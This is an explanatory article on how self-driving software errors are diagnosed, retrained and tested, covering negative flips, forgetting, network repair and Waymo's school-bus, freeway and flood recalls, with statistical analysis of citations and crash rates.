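A crash often results from a decision made several seconds earlier, and just before impact it may be too late to avoid it. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore collect training examples from the four seconds before each simulated crash. They also collect moments when a collision is less than a second away, and moments when the car waits, lags behind or moves off in conflict with what a human driver did in the same recorded scene.

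The cause may also lie in a different part of the software from the one that made the bad decision. If the camera network missed the bus's lights, the planner received a description of a bus with its signals off. Training the planner to stop for that description would teach it to stop for every parked bus, and the camera network would still miss the lights. Causes that involve two features are even harder to find automatically, as with the Waymo release that made an older feature send cars past stopped buses.

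*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the diagnosis for simulated cars. Its program estimates which parts of the camera image influence the driving policy, how uncertain the policy's commands are and how abruptly they change. A vision-language model then labels the behaviour as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and suggests a cause. In one case, a car kept its throttle slightly open as a wrong-way vehicle approached, and braked only at the last moment. The model attributed this to hesitation, since the vehicle had been in view for some time.

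To check the first part of the diagnosis, Do and colleagues hid the image regions that the program had marked as important. This clearly changed the steering, while hiding the same number of random patches hardly changed it. The test, on 13 frames from one sequence, supports the claim that those regions mattered there, but it can't show whether the language model's explanation was right.

### Working out what the car should have done

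A network trained only to imitate good drivers has few examples in its training data of how to recover from its own mistakes. The standard way to collect such examples is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The current network drives, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these situations and actions to the training data and retrain the network. They repeat the process because the new network makes different mistakes, which lead to different situations.

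A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a network makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, and a 20-second drive has 200 steps. A car that never gets back on course after a mistake spends an average of about 19 steps off course, compared with 0.2 steps for a car that has learned to recover within one step.

The main obstacle is getting an expert to supply the right action in the millions of odd situations a driving network can get into. Gong and colleagues point out that doing this for every situation would often be prohibitively expensive. Some versions of DAgger instead rely on a human driver's interventions, or ask for help only when the network is uncertain. A recording of someone driving through the same scene is much cheaper, but it shows the right action only for a car in the same position. If the simulated car has drifted into the next lane or arrived two seconds late,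 copying the recorded driver may cause a crash.

Gong and colleagues replace the expert with a scoring program. Their planner chooses from a fixed set of 4,096 four-second paths. For each collected moment, the program scores up to 1,024 of these paths on safety, comfort, progress and whether they stay on the road and the route. The program relies mostly on the recording of the human driver to pick the best path when the car is still close to where the driver was, and ignores the recording when the car is far away. If no path is acceptable, the program discards the moment, since any label would be misleading.

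Before the extra training, the planner scored 60.7 out of 100 on 272 difficult scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic.

| What the planner trained on | After round 1 | Best round | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings of the same scenarios | 60.8 | 60.8 | only one round |
| Its own simulated driving, with answers from human recordings | 66.4 | 67.3 | 63.6 |
| Its own simulated driving, with answers from the scoring program | 71.3 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
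| The same, with older examples mixed in | 71.6 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Training on the recordings alone barely helped, even though they came from the test scenarios. The planner improved when it trained on situations it had reached itself, and it improved much more when the training answers suited those situations. In the two middle rows, the score eventually fell as training continued, which Gong and colleagues attribute largely to forgetting.

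### Giving the correction enough weight

A correction can be right and still have too little influence on training. If engineers add 50 corrected recordings of lone buses to ten million ordinary samples, only about one sample in 200,000 is a correction. Repeating each recording 1,000 times raises the share to 0.5%, but the network may then memorise those 50 scenes. Gong and colleagues keep up to 4,096 past corrections for later rounds and divide the space among types of scene and mistake, so that the most common types do not fill it.

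Retraining that puts too much weight on recent failures can make a car overcautious. After the first round of Gong and colleagues' training, the planner's collision score rose from 75.6 to 91.4, but its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. A car using that version would have been safer but would often have held up traffic. Progress recovered to 91.8 by the fifth round.

### Negative flips

Retraining can fix some cases and break others. Suppose engineers run the old and new versions of the software on the same 10,000 scenarios, and failures fall from 300 to 200.

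| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 9,550 | 150 |
| Old version failed | 250 | 50 |

Retraining fixed 250 cases and broke 150, but the totals show only the net drop of 100 failures. The 150 broken cases, which the old version handled correctly, are called negative flips, and they make up three-quarters of the new version's failures. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested, here 150/10,000, or 1.5%.

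Failing fewer test scenarios doesn't guarantee a lower risk on the road. If the 150 newly broken situations occur in real traffic ten times as often as the 250 fixed ones, the new version will fail more often than the old one. Some results also change by chance between runs, so testers should first run the old version twice and count how many results differ.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced the measure for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

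Language models behaved similarly. In Xie, Lai and colleagues' *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), moving to a larger model raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points but flipped 2.82% of the answers from right to wrong. Retraining the same model with a new random seed flipped 2.3% to 4.2% of answers from right to wrong on four tasks, although accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

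### Training the new version to agree with the old one

Engineers can reduce negative flips by penalising a new network when its output differs from the old network's, especially on examples the old network got right. With this method, Yan and colleagues cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate stayed at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

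More recent work covers updates like those made to a product in service. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found that adding training data alone causes negative flips in text classifiers. Averaging the weights of the old and new models reduced the flips by up to a factor of three without losing the gain in accuracy. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that must learn new categories. Their method lowered the negative flip rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 9.15% to about 6%.

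*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same measure to a model that answers questions about images and learns to decline those it can't answer. The method leaves the answers unchanged and limits how many correct ones the model may withhold. A moving car has no equally harmless way to decline, because stopping in a lane open to traffic is also a driving decision.

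Most research on reducing negative flips concerns classifiers like these. Each image or sentence has one right label, and the model's answer doesn't affect which input comes next. A driving policy can choose among several good actions, and a slightly different action puts the car in a different position a second later. Agreement with the old version's outputs is therefore a much weaker safeguard for driving.

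### Forgetting in driving models

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. The network uses the same weights in many situations, so changes that reduce errors on the new examples can increase errors on the old ones, and nothing in the new data corrects this. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored older examples into the new training data.

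Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how retraining affects driving in *ContinualDrive*. They took two trained planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and updated each on seven groups of recorded human driving, one group after another. They then tested the original and final versions in the same closed-loop simulations, built from drives not used in the updates. The table below shows how many of 56 scenarios changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass in their main set of runs.

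| How the update changed the network | PlanTF (32 passes before) | Diffusion Planner (48 passes before) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 lost, 4 gained | 14 lost, 3 gained |
| Small added layers only | 12 lost, 4 gained | 28 lost, 2 gained |
| Added layers, with replay | 9 lost, 5 gained | 1 lost, 2 gained |
| Added layers, with limits on the direction of change | 9 lost, 3 gained | 1 lost, 3 gained |

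Across all 12 sequences of PlanTF updates, including those with other random seeds and orders, 146 results changed from pass to fail and 56 from fail to pass. The negative flip rate was about 22%, far above the rates for classifiers. Chance explains some of these changes, since two training runs that differed only in their seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios tested. But chance alone would not have lowered the number of passes in all 12 sequences.

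Most of Diffusion Planner's losses in the second row came from one group, labelled "stationary", which was last in the sequence. When Li and colleagues moved that group to the middle, the planner's performance collapsed after training on it, then largely recovered during the next update. Replay prevented the collapse except when the group came first, because there were no stored examples yet. A company that tested only the last of several updates could miss a collapse in an earlier version, even one it had released.

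After retraining with replay, Diffusion Planner averaged 0.820 on a larger set of 630 scenarios, compared with 0.851 for the original, although the table shows almost no harm from replay. Every other final version from the main runs also scored below its original on the larger set. A regression test with a few dozen scenarios can detect a collapse but easily misses a small general decline.

Forgetting explains only part of the drop in PlanTF's score. When Li and colleagues trained it on all seven groups at once, it scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 when it learned them one at a time and 0.528 for the original planner. More human recordings did not improve its driving, just as they had barely helped Gong and colleagues' planner. Li and colleagues used a fixed training recipe and always kept the last version, whereas a company would try several and reject the bad ones. Their results are good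 evidence that new data can make a planner worse, but their experiments did not test retraining on corrected mistakes.

The retraining experiments also show how a company could approve a worse version. The final versions from all 12 PlanTF sequences scored lower than the original in closed-loop simulation. But six of them predicted recorded human paths more accurately than the original did, so they would have passed a release check based only on recordings.

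Other driving models have also lost abilities during further training. *H2C* (2025) reports that when a standard network for predicting where other road users will go was trained on two more sets of traffic data, its miss rate on the first set rose from about 22% to 50%. In *MindDrive* (2025), a model that combines vision, language and driving did best after two rounds of reinforcement learning in a simulator, and more rounds reduced its success rate from 55% to 45%. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a general vision-language model on driving data can erode the broad knowledge that helps it deal with rare objects, and gives an example in which a fine-tuned model overlooks an obstacle.

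Protecting a planner's existing skills during retraining can make it harder to correct its errors. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several ways of training a planner on its hard cases. One method, which limits changes to the weights that mattered for earlier driving, preserved general driving well but left about 40% of hard cases unsolved, the largest share of any method compared. The paper's own method adds separate modules for hard cases and resulted in 41% fewer forgotten cases than reinforcement learning that changed the whole planning network.

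### Repairing a few weights

Neural network repair changes a network as little as possible to avoid forgetting. In 2021, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur showed how to compute a small change to one layer of a network that provably corrects its output on a chosen list of inputs. For some networks, their method could also correct the output for every input in a mathematically defined region.

For the lone bus, engineers could list 100 camera images and require the output "signals on" for each. The repair would provide a proof that the network gives this output for those 100 images, but not for any others. It also wouldn't guarantee that the network still handles parked delivery vans as before, unless the engineers listed images of those too.

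Repair, like formal verification, is more promising for a planner that receives a list of objects, because engineers can then specify a whole range of distances and speeds. They would still need closed-loop tests, because a correct output at each moment doesn't guarantee that the car ends up in the right place.

### Whether corrections carry over to new scenes

To check whether a correction worked, engineers need to test at least the original failure, new variants of it, and everything the old version could already do. The number of variants needed depends on how low a failure rate they want to claim. By the 3/n rule, 60 random lone-bus scenes without a failure support a failure rate below 5% in that situation, and 3,000 such scenes support a rate below one in 1,000.

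Do and colleagues used their diagnoses to generate new scenarios. For example, if a car had reacted too late to a wrong-way vehicle, a language model wrote more encounters that required early braking. Their program rejected scenarios that the simulator could not run, that broke the laws of physics, or that made a crash unavoidable because other traffic broke the rules. They then retrained four driving models on the rest. The models' average success rates in dangerous encounters rose from 22–37% to 86–93%. Retraining on scenarios from two competing generators raised them only to 42–70%.

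These are large gains, but the test set consisted of scenarios from all three generators, including the one that had supplied the training scenarios. Do and colleagues interpret the results as strong generalisation, which would be more convincing if they had set some scenarios aside before training. The models probably did learn something general, unless nearly all the test scenarios came from the generator used for training. The tests covered five types of dangerous encounter and no ordinary driving, so they could not show whether the cars had started to brake for harmless traffic.

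Gong and colleagues also trained and tested their planner on the same scenarios. As a partial check, they replaced the recorded traffic with cars that react. Training still raised the planner's score from 65.3 to 78.4, so it had not just memorised how each recording unfolds. But the roads and starting positions were the same, and the program that chose the right answers used much the same criteria as the benchmark. The planner could therefore keep a bad habit that neither penalised and still score well.

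The largest improvements come from tests on familiar scenes, while the planners that Li and colleagues tested on unseen drives got worse. This isn't a fair comparison, because they trained on ordinary recordings. A more informative experiment would retrain a planner on its diagnosed mistakes, then count both the fixes and the negative flips on roads it had never trained on.

A correction can also disappear after engineers have tested it. Companies often shrink a network so that it runs on the car's computer. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) shrank the network that drove a small simulated car. After they removed 92% of the network's parameters, the car failed all five driving tasks. They then trained the smaller network to imitate the original.

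When the training examples came only from the hardest task, which combined pedestrians with a stop sign, the car passed the two tasks with stop signs. It failed the three simpler ones, including plain lane following. When the examples came from all five tasks, it passed all five. Engineers who retrain only on the difficult case that caused a failure could therefore make the car fail easy cases it used to pass.

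The researchers then stored the corrected network's numbers as 8-bit integers, a common way to save computing time. The car now failed both stop-sign tasks. In one, it stopped correctly at the line but never set off again in five of eight runs. With a different method of converting the numbers to 8 bits, the car drove through the stop line in four of eight runs. This second version scored better than the first on how closely its commands matched the original network's.

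The network in this experiment had only 6,210 parameters and drove in a very simple simulator, so a full-sized system may not lose the same skills. Developers can still take the easy precaution of running the closed-loop tests after every change to the network, on the exact version that will go into the car.

### Where people come into the company loops

Waymo's loop of Critic, retraining and simulation automates much of the work described above. Waymo can also start a simulation from a recorded road event and continue it with camera and laser-scanner images generated by its World Model, introduced in February (Waymo, 2026). This could provide the new variants of the event needed to test a correction, as long as the generated scenes include the detail that caused the failure.

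Human experts also assess Waymo's driving, but outsiders can't easily tell how often those experts disagree with the Critic, or how many automatically generated corrections go into training without human review. Those numbers would help outsiders judge how likely a shared error is to persist through retraining.

People played a larger part in Zoox's May 2025 correction because engineers changed the software themselves. None of Waymo, Zoox or Motional describes a loop in which the software alone decides that it has corrected an error and installs the new version.

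### When a system needs an engineer

A retraining loop can correct an error with little human help if a program can measure the failure, try alternatives and compare the results. Braking too late when another car cuts in is one such error. The simulator detects the crash, goes back a few seconds and finds a braking response that avoids it. The loop can then vary the gap and speed, train the driving software on some of the variants and test it on the rest. Engineers have to build the loop and check its results, but they don't need to examine each crash.

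An engineer has to correct the error with the lone bus if the score doesn't penalise passing it, or if the judge can't detect the bus's signals either. In both cases the retraining loop records a good drive, so running it more often will not help. Someone also has to decide how long the car should wait when the lights go off but the stop arm is still out. A program can learn from that decision once an engineer has put it into the score or the labels.

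Engineers also have to choose between versions that fail in different ways. Software can count 250 fixes and 150 negative flips, but it can't determine whether avoiding one collision with a cyclist justifies hesitating at more green lights unless someone has already assigned a value to each.

Sometimes the software has no way to behave correctly. Gong and colleagues' planner can follow only the 4,096 paths in its library, and the program discards any moment in which none of them is acceptable. A crash is already unavoidable in some of those moments, but in others a sharper turn might have worked, and the retraining loop will never add that turn to the library.

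## What records from cars in service show

An error that engineers have corrected in simulation can still recur on the road. Recall filings, police citations and crash statistics give some idea of how often this happens, although nobody collected them for that purpose. The fullest record covers how Waymo's robotaxis behave around stopped school buses.

### From the August release to the November fix

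After Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025, a new method of predicting other road users' behavior sometimes caused the software to classify a Waymo car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking it. An older feature meant to avoid blocking buses then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. This release introduced the fault, so it was a negative flip on public roads.

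Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had fully retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a fix. A company committee decided on 30 October to release it outside the normal schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, according to its filing with NHTSA. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

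The company therefore noticed an error that involved no crash and traced it to a combination of two features. But eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. At the rate of two million miles a week given in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

The fix gave staying stopped for a bus with its signals on a higher priority than getting out of a vehicle's way. Waymo did not say in the filing whether engineers did this with a few lines of code or by retraining a model. The later events are therefore evidence about whether companies can correct a driving error, but only indirect evidence about retraining.

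### Violations after the fix

Every school bus in Austin, Texas, carries several cameras that film cars passing it illegally. A contractor's staff filter the clips, and the school district's police decide which ones show a violation. This process is in effect a test oracle for Waymo's cars that shares no software with them. *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025) reported that the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars from the start of the school year in August to 20 November, or about 1.5 a week.

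Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, then said that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the cameras recorded further violations on three days in December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). In one of the December violations, a car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus. Waymo had worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns in various conditions, and said that its performance had improved substantially since the update.

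The Austin numbers are too small to confirm or refute that. The district reported at least five violations, including one on 14 January, in the roughly six school weeks after the fix. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number was nine. If nothing had improved, there would still be about a 12% chance of five or fewer violations. If there was a sixth violation, the relevant figure is the chance of six or fewer, which is 21%.

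On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified in its investigation of Waymo and school buses happened after the fix was complete. The query, which is still open, covers 2,895 vehicles and is meant to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent, because much more time has passed since the fix than between the August release and the fix. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell by about 60%. The fleet also changed in size, and more people were probably watching for violations after the first news reports.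 Still, if the fix had fully solved the problem, there would have been hardly any later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the winter figures. At Austin's earlier rate, that city alone would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so chance can't plausibly explain a drop to none.

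Part of the drop in citations may have causes other than better driving. A citation requires a camera or a witness as well as a police decision, and the first known case, in September 2025, led to none. The Austin district had repeatedly asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travel to and from school. If the company drove less at those hours, it would receive fewer citations even with unchanged software. Waymo's reply did not list the improvements. The first fix was incomplete, but the cars most likely handle school buses much better now than they did in late 2025.

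### Several causes behind one kind of violation

The August release can't explain every violation. Waymo's engineers found the fault while looking into an increase in violations, which implies that some cars had passed extended stop arms before the increase. Atlanta's school district counted six cases, the first in May 2025, three months before the release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin and Atlanta had reported a total of 25 cases by early December, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The fault may have caused some of the other 13 cases without leading to a citation that Waymo counted, but it probably didn't cause all of them.

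NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the case that led the agency to open its investigation. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it close to children who were getting off, then turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the far side. This case also looks different from a car setting off too early. A tester who had varied only the distance to a bus straight ahead would have missed this approach.

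*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the best-documented case after the fix, which involved a human error. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus in the adjacent lane.

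The stopped Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the software but doesn't steer, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people.

The driving policy was right to stop at first. The stop is also slight evidence about which rule the software had learned, because a car that stopped for buses only when other traffic had stopped would have had no reason to stop here. Retraining the policy on this case as an example of a failure to stop would have been a mistake. The remedy could be to train the assistants better, show them a clearer picture or require a second opinion before the car moves. Engineers might also improve the detection of bus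 signals so that the car needs an assistant less often.

| Cases | Known cause | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta cases before the August 2025 release | None given in the recall filing | Unclear |
| Cases that Waymo linked to the recall, September to November 2025 | New predictions combined with an older feature | The priority of waiting over making way |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote assistant | The assistance procedure, or how often the car needs it |
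| Other cases after the fix | Under investigation | Unclear |

Remote assistance can regularly cause violations even if the driving software hardly ever misjudges a bus. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, the cars request help at one in ten, and the assistants get one answer in 500 wrong. That causes an average of one violation every two and a half weeks. A scenario test of the driving software alone would never reveal these violations, because the simulator would either leave out the assistant or supply the right answer.

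### What the 98% comparison measures

Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of Austin's school police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited for passing a bus in the first semester received no further citation, whereas Waymo had received 24 since the start of the school year. This suggests that a citation gets nearly every human driver to stop for buses but had very little effect on how Waymo's software drove.

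But drivers who learned nothing from their tickets could easily produce the same figure. Suppose a driver passes one stopped bus in 1,000 by mistake and meets 20 more that semester after being cited. The chance of getting through all 20 without another violation is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. A fleet with the same error rate that meets 1,000 buses a week will average one violation a week, even though it drives just as well.

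Drivers who receive a ticket may become more careful, but they were probably more careless than average before they got it. A driver cited in December also has little time to be cited again before the semester ends. The 98% figure combines all these effects, so it doesn't measure how much drivers learned.

Waymo says its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be one for every 1,300 to 6,000 encounters nationwide. The true national rate must have been higher, because this counts only Austin's violations, and the rate within Austin must have been higher still. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped bus, which is the number needed for a proper calculation.

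A rate for human drivers is just as hard to find. State school transport directors estimate from surveys that drivers break school bus laws 42 million times a year, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often drivers meet school buses. Waymo's safety board reviewed information on human rates before deciding on the recall. The company's filing doesn't include those rates, so its claim to do better than people around school buses is difficult to check.

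The district police in Austin have issued more than 7,000 violations, of which Waymo received 24, or about one in 290. Waymo's cars did worse than the average driver there if they accounted for less than one in 290 of all encounters with stopped buses. If the city had 700,000 private cars and 200 Waymo cars, each driving five times as far as a private car, Waymo's share would be about one in 700 and its violation rate about 2.4 times the human one. The fleet sizes and mileage are guesses, and most of the 24 violations came before or during the November update. Still, Waymo could plausibly have been worse than human drivers at this task during a period when its overall crash record was much better.

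The police comparison is fairer when it describes what people can expect from a correction. A ticket can change only one person's behaviour, while a software fix reaches every car within weeks. The fix should be judged by the fleet's violation rate per encounter with a stopped bus, which should fall sharply and stay low if the fix works. If Waymo's cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week for the 20 school weeks without a citation, the 3/n rule would put their violation rate below about one in 13,000, provided that every violation led to a citation.

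### One error in every car

Because every car runs the same software, one unusual object can also cause the same crash twice. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

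Waymo called this configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably was. But once it occurred, every Waymo car that met the pickup was likely to make the same error. Two human drivers might also have hit it, but the second driver's chance of doing so would have depended much less on what the first one did. Like scenarios from a single foggy morning, the two crashes therefore provide little more information about the failure rate than one would. Waymo began installing a software update nine days later and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January.

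Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a similar problem nine months earlier. In March 2023 one of its cars drove into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The rear half of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front half, but the software kept predicting the bus's motion from the front half. Cruise updated the software on its fleet and filed a recall for 300 vehicles. In both cases the prediction failed for a vehicle whose two parts moved differently. Waymo's testers might have tried a towed car at an angle if they had generalised from Cruise's crash to everything that bends in the middle, but a description of the bus crash would not have led them directly to a pickup being towed backwards.

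Failures on closed freeways also came in clusters. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones 13 times, on only three dates. In Phoenix, one car entered a zone on 11 April and five more did on 19 April, after driving past signs that closed the ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the failures to the cars not recognising the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

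The mistaken priority resembles the school bus fault. In both cases, the software gave a good reason to move, such as making way for a bus or keeping clear of a hazard, more weight than a reason to remain stopped or keep out of an area. Testing one rule at a time would reveal neither fault. Testers need scenarios in which two rules conflict. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs, and each pair can conflict on many kinds of road.

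### Freeways and floods

Waymo's response to the construction-zone incidents appeared thorough. It stopped driverless freeway trips in May and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. It also gave the cars better information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

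*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It noted that the new incidents had come after the company's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in every city.

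There were 13 incidents before the June update and 11 in the autumn, but the number of closures the cars met in each period isn't public, so the update's effect is hard to judge. It may have solved the cases from the spring but not others, such as moving police blockades and differently arranged cones. If so, the software never handled "construction zone" as a single situation, and testers have the same difficulty with equivalence classes. The autumn incidents do show that Waymo's own validation in June did not predict how the cars would handle closed lanes four months later.

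The company filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering closed lanes and intersections where an officer directs traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes but had finished the intersection update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The intersection recall followed a collision in which something briefly hid an officer from view after the car had obeyed the officer's directions. A scenario test would have exposed the problem only if something, such as a passing van, blocked the car's view of the officer after the instruction, and the oracle checked that the car remembered it.

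A company can restrict where and when its cars drive until it has a fix for a fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles and no final remedy at that point.

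Here perception worked but the decision was wrong, much as in the experiments in which a driving model's planned path ignored an obstacle that its image data contained. The interim remedy didn't change how the software made that decision. It shrank the operational design domain so that the cars would meet fewer floods, which depended on someone predicting where water would collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Such restrictions are still sensible, because they take effect within hours and engineers can check them without knowing what a network has learned. But if violations stop after a restriction, that isn't evidence that the software has learned the rule.

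### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo has a very good crash record. By the company's figures, cited in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), its driverless cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had. In December 2025 the company put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91%. In June 2026, after more than 170 million miles, it claimed a thirteenfold reduction (about 92%), according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026).

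Researchers at Waymo have also published peer-reviewed comparisons. A 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. The researchers had an interest in the result, but US robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data. According to NPR, analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

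The exact percentage is less certain than the direction of the difference, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two. That is a 95% reduction, and one more crash would make it 92.5%. Because a count that small can vary by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82%, which would still be a large benefit, to more than 99%.

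Crash counts can overstate risk when they ignore the distance driven. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). CNN's list of hundreds of allegedly dangerous robotaxi manoeuvres, compiled in June, has the same weakness as a measure of risk. It is more useful as a source of test scenarios, such as cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring emergency road closures.

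A car can react well while following a doubtful rule, as one crash shows. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school. She had minor injuries. Waymo stated that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating how the car should behave near a school when children are arriving, including how fast it should go, which the model leaves out. A driver who had slowed to 10 mph because children were nearby might have avoided her even with slower reactions.

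### How one wrong rule disappears in an average

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record while getting one rule badly wrong, because most serious crashes don't involve that rule. Suppose again that human drivers would be expected to have 40 serious crashes, this time over 200 million miles, and that robotaxis cause two over the same distance. Suppose the robotaxis meet a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, or 200,000 times in all, which is consistent with about 2,000 encounters in two million miles of driving each week. Suppose also that one in 10,000 illegal passes hits a child.

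| How often the fleet illegally passes a stopped bus | Illegal passes | Expected crashes with a child | Reduction in serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| One bus in 1,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 94.95% |
| One bus in 10 | 20,000 | 2 | 90% |
| Every bus | 200,000 | 20 | 45% |

In this example, a fleet that ignored every school bus would still be safer overall than human drivers. At the error rates that Austin's records suggest, the effect on the average is far too small to show up in any crash statistic. Citations and camera footage are therefore more useful than crashes for checking a single rule, because they record each violation, and in the example there are 10,000 violations for every child hit.

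If only the average number of people hurt matters, 38 prevented crashes outweigh two hundredths of a crash. That is a strong argument for letting the cars drive, but a much weaker one against fixing the rule, because the company could fix it and still prevent the other crashes. The risk also falls on different people, since children who get off school buses gain little from the fleet's skill at avoiding collisions between cars at junctions. And the one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption. It depends on the car detecting a child in time, and the car might fail to do that in the same conditions that made it miss the bus's signals.

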